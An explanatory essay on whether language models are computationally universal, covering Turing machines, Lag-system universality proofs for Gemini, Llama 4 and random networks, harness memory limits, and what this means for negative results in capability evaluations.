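# Can an AI model imitate any program or agent, and what can capability evaluations then rule out?

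## Universal machines, emulation and what a capability claim says

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as write working software, find a security flaw, or keep a long project going without help. Evaluators also want to know what the system cannot do, since a developer may cite an inability as a reason to release it or guard it less closely. According to a result from the theory of computation, language models, the networks behind chatbots, can in principle run any computer program if someone supplies the right text and the surrounding software handles it correctly. Some conclude that a failed test may mean only that nobody found the right text.

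The conclusion rests on ideas that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936, before electronic computers existed.

### Turing machines and the universal machine

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that models a person calculating by rote. It has a tape divided into squares, each of which holds one symbol or a blank, and a head that scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. A finite table of rules determines each step from only the current state and the scanned symbol. Each rule covers one combination of state and symbol, and specifies which symbol to print, whether to move one square left or right or stay put, and which state to enter next.

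The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that prints 0101 and so on forever using only two rules. The tape starts out as all 0s. In state 1, when the machine reads a 0, it leaves the 0 alone, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2, when it reads a 0, it prints a 1, moves right and returns to state 1. A machine with a few more rules can add. A row of 1s stands for the number one less than its length, so four 1s stand for 3 and five 1s stand for 4. To add 3 and 4, the machine starts with these two rows separated by a single 0. It erases the leftmost 1, changes the 0 between the rows to a 1, then goes back and erases one more 1 from the left. Eight 1s remain, which stand for 7.

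Turing assumed that the tape never runs out and that it does not matter how long a computation takes, so "computable" in his sense means computable in theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. If no Turing machine can compute a function, even endless tape and time do not help, which makes a negative result very strong. A positive result is correspondingly weak because it does not show that the computation could finish within a human lifetime.

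Each machine described so far does one job. Turing also designed a universal machine, which can do the job of any other machine whose rule table is written on its tape as ordinary text. One region of the tape holds this table, and another holds a running record of the other machine's tape contents, head position and state. The universal machine reads the current state and scanned symbol from the latest entry in the record, then searches the table, letter by letter, for the rule that begins with that pair. It copies the entry out again with the changes that the rule prescribes, then repeats the process.

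When the 0101 machine is in state 2 and scanning a 0, the universal machine finds the rule for that combination and writes a new entry in which that square holds a 1, the head is one square further right, and the state is 1. It does this entirely by finding, comparing, copying and erasing strings of letters. Its own rules never change, so giving it a new job only requires putting new text on the tape.

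Computer scientists call a device *universal*, or Turing-complete, if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given a suitable input and unlimited time and memory. An ordinary laptop would be universal if its memory were unlimited. Someone still has to program a universal machine for each task, but nobody has to engineer a new machine. Turing made this point in 1948, writing that "the office work of 'programming' the universal machine" replaces that engineering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) reproduces the passage.

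### How far the Church-Turing thesis reaches

A universal machine can run whatever any Turing machine can run. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed independently in 1936, a Turing machine can carry out every *effective method*. A method is effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, reaches its result in a finite number of steps when followed without error, can be carried out by a person with paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity from that person. Long multiplication is an effective method, but an instruction such as "think of a good opening line" can't be part of one because following it takes ingenuity.

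Because the thesis links an informal idea to a formal one, most logicians have held that it can't be proved, though a few, including Saul Kripke, have argued that it can. Turing said that a closely related claim was better suited to propaganda than to proof. There is still good evidence for the thesis, because Church, Turing, Emil Post and others tried to define an effective method precisely in very different ways, and every attempt picked out the same class of functions.

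People often credit Turing with more than this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that Turing had proven that his universal machine can compute any function that any computer of any architecture can compute. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* corrects him, saying that Turing proved the universal machine can compute whatever any *Turing machine* can, and that the thesis is only that this includes whatever a person can calculate by rote. Whether a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, including brains, to any desired accuracy is a separate question that depends on the laws of physics, and the current edition treats it as open.

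An *agent*, here, is anything that picks actions in response to what it observes, whether a person, a program or an AI system. An agent that already runs on an ordinary digital computer is a program, so a universal machine can run it. Extending this conclusion to a person requires an extra premise about physics or about brains, which Turing's theorem does not establish.

### Emulating a program and imitating an agent

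The universal machine *emulates* the 0101 machine. Emulating a program means reproducing its outputs exactly on all of its inputs. *Imitation* is a weaker requirement, met when a system behaves approximately as an agent would over some range of situations.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game. He worried that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the words, an opinion poll would have to settle it. In the game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the woman tries to help and the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part. The test, which MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015) quotes in its course text, is whether the interrogator now decides wrongly as often as before. Because the standard is the interrogator's error rate, a machine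 could meet it while answering every question differently from any particular man.

The difference between emulation and imitation matters for capability testing. An exact emulation of a strong chess program makes the same moves, so it wins every game the original would win from the same positions. A system that imitates how a grandmaster talks about chess may lose to a beginner. The two claims also need different evidence. Agreement between two programs on a thousand inputs is a fair reason to expect agreement on similar inputs, but the programs may still differ on the next one. Establishing emulation requires a proof or a check of every elementary step from which the computation is built. The theorems about language models concern emulation, while a chatbot that a user asks to answer like a tax lawyer is imitating one.

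### How a language model generates text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The *model*, in the sense that matters here, is the trained network alone, with its weights fixed. It takes a text and returns a probability for each token that might come next, p(next token | text so far). That is all it does. To get a sentence out of it, a piece of software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends the token to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. The cycle repeats until the model produces a special stop token or the text fills the *context window*, the longest text that the model can read at once. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the single steps. For three tokens a, b and c:

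p(a, b, c | text) = p(a | text) × p(b | text, a) × p(c | text, a, b)

Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the growing text can serve as working memory, rather like the record on the universal machine's tape.

The software that runs this cycle is the *harness*. In a simple chatbot it does little else. In a more elaborate product it also stores earlier output, selects which parts of a long text the model sees at each step, and runs tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser. A model and its harness, tools and memory together form a *system*. Evaluations test the whole system, so the same weights may pass a test with one harness after failing it with another.

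Writers on universality do not always distinguish a model from the system it is part of. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) state their main result as one about language models, which they say can simulate any algorithm on any input. In the terms used here, they prove that a particular system is universal, because they analyse a model inside a loop. The loop gives the model the same instructions at every step, slides its window along a string that may grow far longer than the window, and always takes the most probable token. The string has to be stored outside the network, and something has to move the window.

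### What "can" and "cannot" assert

A tester who reports that a system can do some task X is claiming that the system does X with at least one combination of prompt, tools and *budget* (an allowance of tokens, time, money and attempts). A single success establishes this, provided it was not a fluke. A system that guesses at four-option questions, for example, will get about a quarter of them right by chance.

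"The system cannot do X" has a different logical form. Taken literally, it means that the system fails with every prompt, every set of tools and every budget.

- Can: there exist a prompt p, tools t and a budget b such that the system, given p, t and b, does X.
- Cannot: for all p, t and b, the system, given p, t and b, does not do X.

One counterexample refutes the second claim, but no list of failures that a tester could compile would prove it, because too many prompts would remain untried. If a model's vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens, and a million trials would cover almost none of them.

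This alone is not a problem, because scientists accept many general claims on finite evidence when they have reason to think the untried cases resemble the tried ones. But if the system is universal and some program performs task X, then some prompt will get the system to perform X. The claim that no prompt can do so is therefore false before testing starts, and it stays false however many prompts fail.

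Lewandowski and colleagues use this point to dispute well-known claims that language models cannot plan, cannot reason logically or mathematically, or cannot correct their own mistakes without outside feedback. Researchers have often supported these claims by showing that systems fail at trivial tasks. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that, because the models in question are universal, these failures show that the experimenters' prompts did not draw out the right computation, rather than that the models have an inherent computational limit.

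### The argument against negative findings

Put in steps, and extended from programs to agents, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system is universal: with a suitable prompt and enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation.
2. Every agent that runs on a computer is a program.
3. So, for every such agent, some prompt makes the system behave as that agent would.
4. So, when the system fails a test that some such agent would pass, the failure shows only that the testers did not find the prompt.

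Step 2 is safer than it may look. We can treat an agent as a rule that takes everything observed so far and returns the next action. If the agent runs on a computer, some program computes that rule, and a universal system can compute it too if its input contains the program and the observations. If the agent acts partly at random, the system also needs a source of random numbers. The open question about brains does not affect this step, because any agent that runs on a computer can serve as the benchmark.

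Step 3 means only that some prompt exists for each agent, possibly a different prompt for each. The prompt may be long, a person may not recognise it as an instruction, and it may be unknown to everyone.

The problem with step 4 is the word "only". Lewandowski and colleagues make a similar but weaker claim, that a failure can "in principle" count as a failure of prompt engineering, the craft of finding inputs that work. They grant that the necessary prompt may be long and have little structure, that automated searches struggle with such prompts, and that computational complexity limits what anyone can draw out in practice. They also report that untrained networks with random weights are universal under the same kind of loop, once a suitable code translates the symbols. If step 4 were right as stated, a developer would learn no more from a failed test of a frontier system than from a failed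 test of a random network.

The same four steps apply to people, since Turing observed in 1948 that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. If such a man fails an organic chemistry exam, the argument implies that he lacked only a sufficiently detailed set of instructions. The examiners would rightly be unmoved, because they never meant to test whether instructions exist that would have let him pass.

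Capability evaluations are meant to answer questions that depend on more than universality. Someone has to supply the program, and if a prompt spells out the whole solution, it is unclear how much of the resulting ability belongs to the system and how much to whoever wrote the prompt. Running the program takes steps and memory, and finding the right prompt takes search, but every real system has limited resources. The system also has to run the program reliably, since one wrong token may ruin a computation thousands of steps long.

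## How a language model can be made to run any program

To prove that a system can run every program, it is enough to show that it can run one universal Turing machine, because that machine can run all the others. Dale Schuurmans, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and Google, and several co-authors have done this for existing language models. Their later proofs use the Lag system, which the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. It is a simple device that works much like a language model in a loop.

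### Editing memory through a moving window

A Lag system consists of a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. At each step it reads a fixed number of symbols at the start of the string, finds the rule for that combination, appends the rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol.

Suppose the system reads two symbols at a time and the string is 0 1 H 0, where H marks a place. The system appends the first symbol it reads, flipping it (0 to 1, or 1 to 0) if the second is H.

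| Step | Symbols read | Symbol appended | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 | 0 | 1 H 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 H | 0 (flipped) | H 0 0 0 |
| 3 | H 0 | H | 0 0 0 H |
| 4 | 0 0 | 0 | 0 0 H 0 |

After four steps, every symbol has moved from the front of the string to the back once, so the string is in its original order, except that the 1 to the left of H is now a 0. The string behaves like a rotating ring. Although the rule never reads more than two symbols at a time, it has changed the memory at the marked place and left the rest alone.

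The instruction is shorthand for eight rules, one for each pair of symbols that can occur. (The pair H H can't, because there is only one H.) These rules determine what happens to a string of any length.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) point out in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a language model becomes a Lag system if the harness changes where the window sits. In ordinary generation, once the text outgrows the window, the model sees only the most recent part. In their version, the window starts at the beginning of the text and advances one symbol at a time, while the harness adds each output to the end. They grant that this may look peculiar, since the model was trained to predict the symbol right after the window. When the whole text fits inside the window, the two procedures are the same.

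Running a Turing machine takes more than flipping one bit, because the machine also has a state and a head that moves. Schuurmans and colleagues therefore encode three things in each symbol of the Lag system: the contents of one tape square, the machine's state if the head is on that square, and a control mark that coordinates the head's movements.

The head can move left easily because, when the window shows a square whose right-hand neighbour holds the head, the rule can copy the head's mark onto that square as the square goes to the back. Moving right is harder because the head's square has already gone to the back by the time its right-hand neighbour reaches the front of the window. Marks can therefore only pass leftwards, so the rules must send them round almost the whole ring until one reaches the right-hand neighbour from the other side. For a string of n symbols, a left move takes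 2n steps of the window and a right move takes roughly n³.

The rules so far replace one symbol with another, so the string never gets longer, but a Turing machine may need more tape than its input filled. A few extra rules therefore append two symbols. When the head reaches the marker at the end of the tape, one of these rules writes a blank square there, followed by the marker. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that the system would not be universal without these rules. In practice, the harness has to let the model write one or two symbols before the window moves, and the model ends each turn with a stop token.

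### Why checking each rule once is enough

Schuurmans (2023) had already proved one model universal by a different route in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. He connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to an external memory and used them to simulate a very small universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols. He wrote one prompt for each state, describing in a terse programming notation of his own what the machine should do if the current square held a 1 and what it should do otherwise. The model selected the case that applied. A simple text-matching program then stored the new symbol, moved the head and fetched the prompt for the next state.

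Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state behaves the same whichever symbol it reads, so Schuurmans had 29 cases to check. He ran them all and printed the results.

The weakness of this proof is that the text-matching program does part of the computation. Schuurmans and colleagues removed that program in 2024 by translating the same small Turing machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. They put copies of the list of rules into a system prompt, a fixed text that precedes everything else the model reads. Then they gave gemini-1.5-pro-001, another Google model, each pair of symbols and compared its answer with the list. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the model got all 2,027 right.

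Lewandowski and colleagues cut the list to 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. They also moved to a Llama 4 model whose weights anyone can download, because Google had deprecated a Gemini model the group had relied on. An automated search found the system prompt by trial and error, using feedback about the rules the model had just got wrong.

The 1,857 short tests are enough to prove, by induction, that the model matches the Lag system in computations of any length. Suppose that after some number of steps the model's string matches the Lag system's string. The window now contains a pair of symbols from the list. The model gave the right output for this pair during the check, and it will give the same output again because it is deterministic and its only input is the system prompt and the pair. So the two strings still match after the next step. Since they matched at the start, they match for as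 long as the computation runs.

The proof works only because the model reads so little at a time that its possible inputs form a short list, and the testers have tried them all. In an ordinary conversation, the model reads everything written so far, so nearly every new token creates an input that nobody has tested.

The induction also requires the model to be strictly deterministic, so the experimenters used greedy decoding and fixed every random seed. If a hosted model gave a different answer to the same pair once in a million steps, the guarantee would end at that step. And the harness must be able to store a string that grows without limit. The next section covers critics' further objections to how universality proofs treat context windows and numerical precision.

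### A transformer built to follow prompts

Lewandowski and colleagues start from a trained model and look for a prompt that works. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, instead design a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and choose its weights by hand. They prove that this single transformer can compute every computable function if it receives the right prompt. The order of the claims matters:

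- There is one transformer such that,
- for every computable function f, there is a finite prompt p such that,
- for every input x, the transformer reads p followed by x and eventually writes f(x).

The prompt is a program in a small language that works on two tapes. Its instructions move a head left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current square holds a particular symbol, or halt. The scheme needs only 23 different tokens. As the transformer runs the program, it writes each instruction it carries out into its chain of thought, the intermediate text that precedes the answer. It doesn't store the tapes themselves, but it can work out what each one contains at any point from this log of moves and writes. The input is also given as a log, as if an earlier process had written it onto the tape.

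Qiu and colleagues rule out some ways the theorem might be trivial. The transformer can't have memorised every function, because it is finite and there are infinitely many functions. The prompt can't list all the answers, because it is also finite and there may be infinitely many inputs. The steps that translate inputs and outputs run too quickly to do the computing themselves.

The construction works by putting the method for solving a task in the prompt. In one example, the prompt is a complete program, written by a person, that checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. The transformer follows it one instruction at a time.

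The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. Its proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't apply to any model on sale. Both the theorem and the Llama result require the rules of a universal machine and a program for that machine to run. Qiu and colleagues build the rules into the weights, whereas Lewandowski and colleagues write them into the system prompt.

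### Untrained networks pass the same test

Schuurmans and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with a conjecture, which they called extreme, that an untrained language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer. Lewandowski and colleagues then tested this idea on three types of small network, including one with the attention mechanism that transformers use.

A random network can't follow a written list of rules, so the experimenters replaced the system prompt with a codebook. An encoder network turned each symbol of the Lag system into a code made of numbers, and a decoder network turned codes back into symbols. The experimenters trained both on all 1,857 rules and left the random network unchanged. They repeated this with 30 random starting points. Very small networks failed, but once the codes were 64 numbers long, every run produced a codebook with which the random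 network got every rule right. The fastest run took about 1,000 rounds of training.

The induction argument implies that those networks are universal when the loop and codebook are in place. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that a model's computational power does not come from training, which fits their view that a model's failures are due to how it is prompted.

The random network's weights came from a random number generator that had no information about the rules, so all of that information must have entered through the codebook. The codebook was easily large enough to hold it. Its 249 codes of 64 numbers each contain nearly 16,000 numbers, while a plain list of the outputs for all 1,857 rules would take only about 15,000 bits.

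Only the network could combine two symbols into a result, because the codebook translates one symbol at a time. But the network combined them in an arbitrary way, and training arranged the codes so that these combinations gave the right results.

### Who supplies the ability

The proofs place the rules of the universal machine in different parts of the system and leave the network with different jobs.

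| Proof | Where the universal machine's rules are | What the network does at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Schuurmans, with external memory | 15 stored prompts | Decides which of two written cases applies |
| Schuurmans and colleagues, with Gemini | The system prompt | Finds a pair in a list and gives its output |
| Lewandowski and colleagues, with Llama 4 | The system prompt | Finds a pair in a list and gives its output |
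| Lewandowski and colleagues, untrained networks | The codebook | Combines two codes in a fixed, random way |
| Qiu and colleagues | Weights set by hand | Carries out the next instruction of the program |

In the proofs about existing models, the network only has to get a short list of cases right. A programmer could replace Flan-U-PaLM with a 29-entry table, or Llama 4 with a 1,857-entry table, and the system would run exactly the same computations. Schuurmans and colleagues prove a similar result. A 4-gram model, which predicts each symbol from the three before it and can be just a lookup table, can emulate any Turing machine in their kind of loop.

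So the argument that a system's failures are failures of prompting because the system is universal applies to lookup tables as well as random networks. If a lookup table in a suitable loop fails to find a security flaw in a piece of software, we could truthfully say that the right input exists and nobody found it. But this doesn't help a developer who wants to know how a frontier model differs from the lookup table, since both are universal.

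The harness can also supply the ability to run any program. Cui, Wei and He (2026) note in *Position* that if the harness can run Python programs, the whole system is universal whatever the model does.

Changing one part at a time can show which part supplies an ability. If the prompt "find the security flaw in this code" works with one model and fails with another in the same harness, the difference comes from the models. If a prompt spells out every step of a flaw-finding program, and a lookup table could follow it just as well, the ability came from whoever wrote the program. That person gained little from the model, because an ordinary laptop would run the program faster.

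With most real prompts, which may include a hint, a worked example or a partial plan, both the prompt and the weights contribute to the result. The size of the prompt is some guide to how much each contributes. A ten-word prompt that leads a model to solve thousands of unfamiliar problems can't contain the solutions, even if the words look like nonsense, so the weights or the tools must supply most of what is needed. If a prompt contains 1,857 rules and the model reproduces them, that is weak evidence of anything beyond careful reading.

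The automated search for the Llama prompt identified the rules the model had got wrong by checking its outputs against correct ones, which the experimenters already had for every rule. The training that produced the codebooks also relied on known correct outputs. Finding a prompt for an unsolved problem this way would first require a way to recognise a right answer. A later section covers the resources such a search needs.

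### When a physical system counts as running a program

Philosophers were arguing over a similar puzzle well before language models existed. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. For example, a rock might pass through three distinct physical states in three seconds, and an automaton might go from state A to state B and back to A. If we define "A" as the rock's first or third state and "B" as its second, then the rock has also gone through A, B, A. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

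Putnam and Searle both meant this as an objection to the idea that having a mind means running the right program. If rocks and walls run every program, then running a particular one can't be what makes something a mind.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's definition is too weak because it only requires a system to match a single sequence of events that actually happened. Chalmers argued that a system runs a program only if it would also have followed the program from other starting states and with other inputs. Putnam's rock fails this test because nothing about it determines what it would have done if we had given the automaton a different input. Chalmers also required the parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system.

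The random network has a much stronger claim to be running a program than the rock does. The person who interprets the rock can write down the code only after seeing what the rock did, and needs a new code for the next run. Lewandowski and colleagues fixed their codebook in advance, and it works for every starting string, so the system would have responded correctly to a different string too. There is therefore a good case that the network, codebook and loop together run the universal machine, and that the result is not just a trick of interpretation.

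But Chalmers's test applies to the combination, so we can't tell from a pass how much the random weights contributed. Similarly, when someone gets a sum right with a calculator, we can't tell whether they know arithmetic. An examiner who wants to know what the person can do alone has to take the calculator away.

### Programmability

Lewandowski and colleagues respond to the objection that universality does not distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, since both can run any program. They argue that the networks differ in *programmability*, which they define as "the degree of ease in directing behaviour". A person can direct a trained model in plain English, but must first train a codebook to direct a random network. On this view, learning from human text gives the model an interface that people can use.

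They extend this account to the later stages of training. A model trained to follow instructions responds well to requests that would previously have needed a carefully engineered prompt, so developers have taken over some of the prompt-writing from users. Training models to reason at length before answering reduces the user's share further, because the text they write for themselves serves as a better prompt than the one they received.

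The early experiments show that a system that can provably run any program can still be hard to program. Schuurmans reported that some of the models he tried did not work at all, and that he had to keep his prompts extremely compact. Flan-U-PaLM reliably followed instructions of the form "if this, then that", but he could not get it to reliably handle "if this, then that, otherwise something else", which is a basic construction in programming. He had to rewrite his whole program to avoid it. He expected better models to have less trouble.

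Programmability is a sensible idea, but accepting it removes most of the grounds for doubting negative findings. If training changes how easily people can draw a behaviour out of a model, then a failed test is evidence of how hard that behaviour is to draw out. If skilled testers spend a month trying to get a system to design a working exploit, with good tools and many attempts, and never succeed, they have learned that the behaviour is hard for people like them to get from this system in that time, even though they haven't ruled out that some prompt would work. Nobody could learn this from a proof that also covers random networks.

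The concept of programmability still needs a good deal of work before an evaluator could use it. Lewandowski and colleagues offer no general scale for it. They count the rounds of training needed to find a codebook for a random network, but that count doesn't measure how hard it is to get a trained model to write an exploit. The difficulty also depends on who is giving the directions. Lewandowski and colleagues say only that a trained model is more programmable for a user who understands natural language. A security researcher who knows which part of a program to look at may get an exploit in an afternoon that a novice would never get, and an automated search may succeed where both fail. An evaluator reporting a figure for programmability would have to state who was trying, with what help and for how long.

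## How memory and surrounding software set what a fixed model can compute

The universality proofs for Gemini and Llama 4 work only if the harness stores a string that can grow without limit and moves a window along it. Most chatbots handle long texts differently. Cui and colleagues argue that how a system handles long texts affects its computational power more than the network does, and they prove that some common methods leave the system far short of universal.

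### One fixed system or a series of models

Cui and colleagues describe a system as a model, a decoding rule that picks each token, and a *context manager*. The context manager is the part of the harness that stores the whole text, selects the model's input at each step and determines what happens to the new token. The system counts as universal only if it can run programs on inputs of every length without changes to any of these three parts.

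Many published proofs don't meet this condition. Cui and colleagues list 14 works in which the context window grows with the input or the running time. In most of them, the model also calculates with more digits as the text gets longer. Qiu and colleagues' hand-built transformer is on the list because its window must hold a log of every move it has made.

A model with a window of 200,000 tokens keeps the same window as a conversation grows. A proof that lets the window grow with the text is therefore about a series of models, one for each length of text. Cui and colleagues compare this to electronic circuits. A circuit that adds two eight-digit numbers has no wires for a ninth digit. An engineer can design a larger circuit for any given length, but that doesn't make any one circuit universal. Such proofs can still help work out how large a model a job of a given size would need.

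### Four ways to handle a long text

Because a powerful enough context manager could do all the computing itself, Cui and colleagues mostly study simple ones. These can move a window, add or remove tokens at the ends of a stored string, and keep a small, fixed amount of other information.

In a system that summarises, the model writes a summary when the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the older text with it, and the model carries on. Coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code have a command for this. Everything the system has kept from the text it has read is always inside the window. A Turing machine could do the same job by reading the input once from left to right, with enough tape for one window and some scratch space for working out the next token. The amount of tape doesn't depend on the length of the input. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can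 only be in finitely many different conditions, so it is a finite automaton. A system that only summarises can therefore recognise only *regular languages*, which are the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise.

Such a system can't check whether two strings are identical if they can be any length. Suppose its summary can take 1,000 different values, and it must determine whether the ten binary digits before a # sign match the ten after it. There are 1,024 possible first halves, so at least two of them, A and B, must lead to the same summary. Once the system has replaced the first half with that summary, it can't tell which one it read. It will therefore give the same answer for A#A and B#A, and one of those answers will be wrong. With a longer summary, the same problem occurs for longer strings.

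**Appending to a queue.** The harness runs the model as a Lag system, as in the previous section, but adds only one token for each one it deletes, so the string's length never changes. A Turing machine can simulate this process with about as many tape squares as the input has tokens, so the system never has more than *linear* memory, meaning memory proportional to the length of the input.

The system can also use all of that memory. Schuurmans and colleagues showed that rules of this kind can run any Turing machine whose memory use grows at most linearly with the length of its input. Cui and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with a two-token window can follow any such list of rules. Its attention mechanism picks out the two tokens, a set of units (one for each possible pair) identifies the pair, and the output layer gives the token assigned to it. This system can check whether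 two strings match by going round the ring and marking off one symbol at a time. It runs out of room on problems that need much more memory than their input takes up, unless the user pads the input with blanks or, as Schuurmans and colleagues proposed, the harness lets the model add two tokens in one step.

Schuurmans let Flan-U-PaLM read and write an external memory. On its own, he notes, a model with a bounded window and a deterministic decoding rule is a finite automaton. The external memory can take a new entry whenever the simulated Turing machine moves onto a new tape square, so it serves as the unlimited tape and makes the whole system universal. He deliberately kept the text-matching program outside the model weak, so that nobody could credit the universality to it.

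A harness that can run Python makes the system universal whatever the model does, because the harness could pass the user's input straight to the Python interpreter and ignore the model's output.

| What the harness does with long text | Memory available | What the system can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises older text | Constant | Regular languages at most |
| Appends one token and deletes one | Proportional to the input | Whatever a Turing machine can with that much tape |
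| Reads and writes an external store | Unlimited | Everything computable |
| Runs programs | Unlimited | Everything computable, whatever the model |

The table ranks what is possible in principle over inputs of every length, which can be a poor guide to performance. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by trying digits and backtracking when stuck. Models that periodically replaced their working with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept everything in one long chain of thought failed once it passed a certain length. Sudoku suits summarising because the grid never grows, so a solver needs only a fixed amount of memory however long it searches. Making the models without summaries bigger helped, but doubling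 their numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

Brösamle and Eckstein also prove that transformers with summaries can simulate Turing machines. Their result is consistent with that of Cui and colleagues because they build a new transformer for each limit on the amount of tape. Its depth and width grow slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of that limit. They calculate that ordinary 16-bit rounding suffices for their constructions up to contexts of around 10^38 tokens, far longer than any text. So in practice, limited precision looks like a much smaller obstacle than limited memory.

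### What a model can compute in a single pass

All these arrangements let the model run many times. If it has to answer immediately, with no chain of thought, its number of layers also limits what it can compute. A network with 80 layers does 80 sequential rounds of calculation, whether the question is ten tokens long or ten thousand.

Computer scientists describe this limit with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. *TC0* is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. These circuits can use NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY gates. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

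Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey proofs that a transformer without chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0, even if its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. The usual proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit, and because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit has a fixed depth. The circuit needs MAJORITY gates because attention averages over all the tokens.

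If the number of digits is fixed as well, the transformer is limited to a smaller class called AC0, which has no MAJORITY gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits can't determine whether most of their inputs are 1s. So no transformer with fixed precision can determine in a single pass whether 1s outnumber 0s in strings of every length.

The TC0 result is harder to turn into a list of things a model can't do, because nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length) lies outside TC0, though most researchers believe that many do. If a limit holds for transformers whose precision grows with the input, it also holds for transformers with fixed precision, whereas a universality proof that relies on growing precision may not carry over.

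Chain of thought removes the limit because each new token gives the network another pass. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, idealised transformers that can write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. An evaluator who forbids intermediate text therefore tests a much weaker system than one who allows it.

### A transformer alone and an agent with memory

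*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision is still not universal when it can write unlimited text and see all of it, so that no context manager has to discard anything. The paper also proves that such a transformer can't even do arithmetic on sums of every length.

The proof uses repetitive inputs, such as 1+1+1. Transformers commonly track the distance between two tokens by rotating through a set of angles, like clock hands. If the model stores angles to a fixed number of decimal places, only finitely many angles exist, so the pattern repeats after some number of positions, C. The proof compares a very long sum with one that has C fewer copies of "+1". The attention mechanism cannot distinguish each extra copy in the longer sum from an enormous number of the others. The proof then considers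 two cases.

- The weight on each extra copy is so small that it rounds to zero, so the extra copies change nothing.
- The weight is above zero, but so many tokens share it that their total overflows. Under the rounding rules that Qiao and colleagues assume, every weight then becomes zero in both sums.

Either way, the network ends up with the same internal values for both sums. It therefore writes the same sequence of tokens and gives the same answer, although the correct answers differ by C.

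This proof relies on extremely long sums. Even with only three decimal places, it needs more than a million repetitions, so it can't explain why a model gets a sum of 30 terms wrong.

Qiao and colleagues also consider a transformer with unlimited precision. They show that changing one earlier token in a text of n tokens can shift the output scores by at most

constant × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where L is the number of layers and the constant depends on the model. This shrinks towards zero as n grows. In a long enough sum, changing one digit may therefore barely move the scores, even though the correct answer has changed. So no such model can do arithmetic at every length if its top choice must always lead by some fixed margin. Without this or a similar condition, Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be universal.

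An agent built from the same kind of transformer can do more by keeping a Turing machine's tape in an external memory. On each cycle, the transformer reads the whole memory to check whether the machine has halted. If it hasn't, a simple tool fetches the few symbols around the head, the transformer writes their replacements, and another tool puts these back. The memory may grow very long, but the halting check only looks for one particular state. The transformer works out what to write from a short text, so it never has to do a long calculation at once. Each cycle carries out one step of the machine, so if the machine is universal, this single agent can run every program.

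Qiao and colleagues used much shorter problems in their experiments. They gave 1,300 arithmetic expressions, each with 1 to 30 operators, to Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.5-air, three openly available models some way behind the current frontier. In one condition, the model received the whole expression and had to answer in a single response, with room to reason. In the other, an agent kept the expression in memory. The model chose which operator to work out next, a tool fetched that operator and its two numbers, the model calculated the result in a separate call, and a tool wrote it back to memory. The tools did no arithmetic and didn't check the answers.

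On expressions with 30 operators, the agents beat the single models by 23 percentage points for Llama, 18 for Qwen and 35 for GLM. On short expressions, they did no better than the single models and sometimes did worse, because every extra call can introduce a mistake. Over all lengths, the GLM agent's accuracy was 83.38%, against 72.92% for the single model. The agent made 126 mathematical errors instead of 341, but 90 of its attempts failed because an output was cut off or in the wrong format, compared with 11 for the single model.

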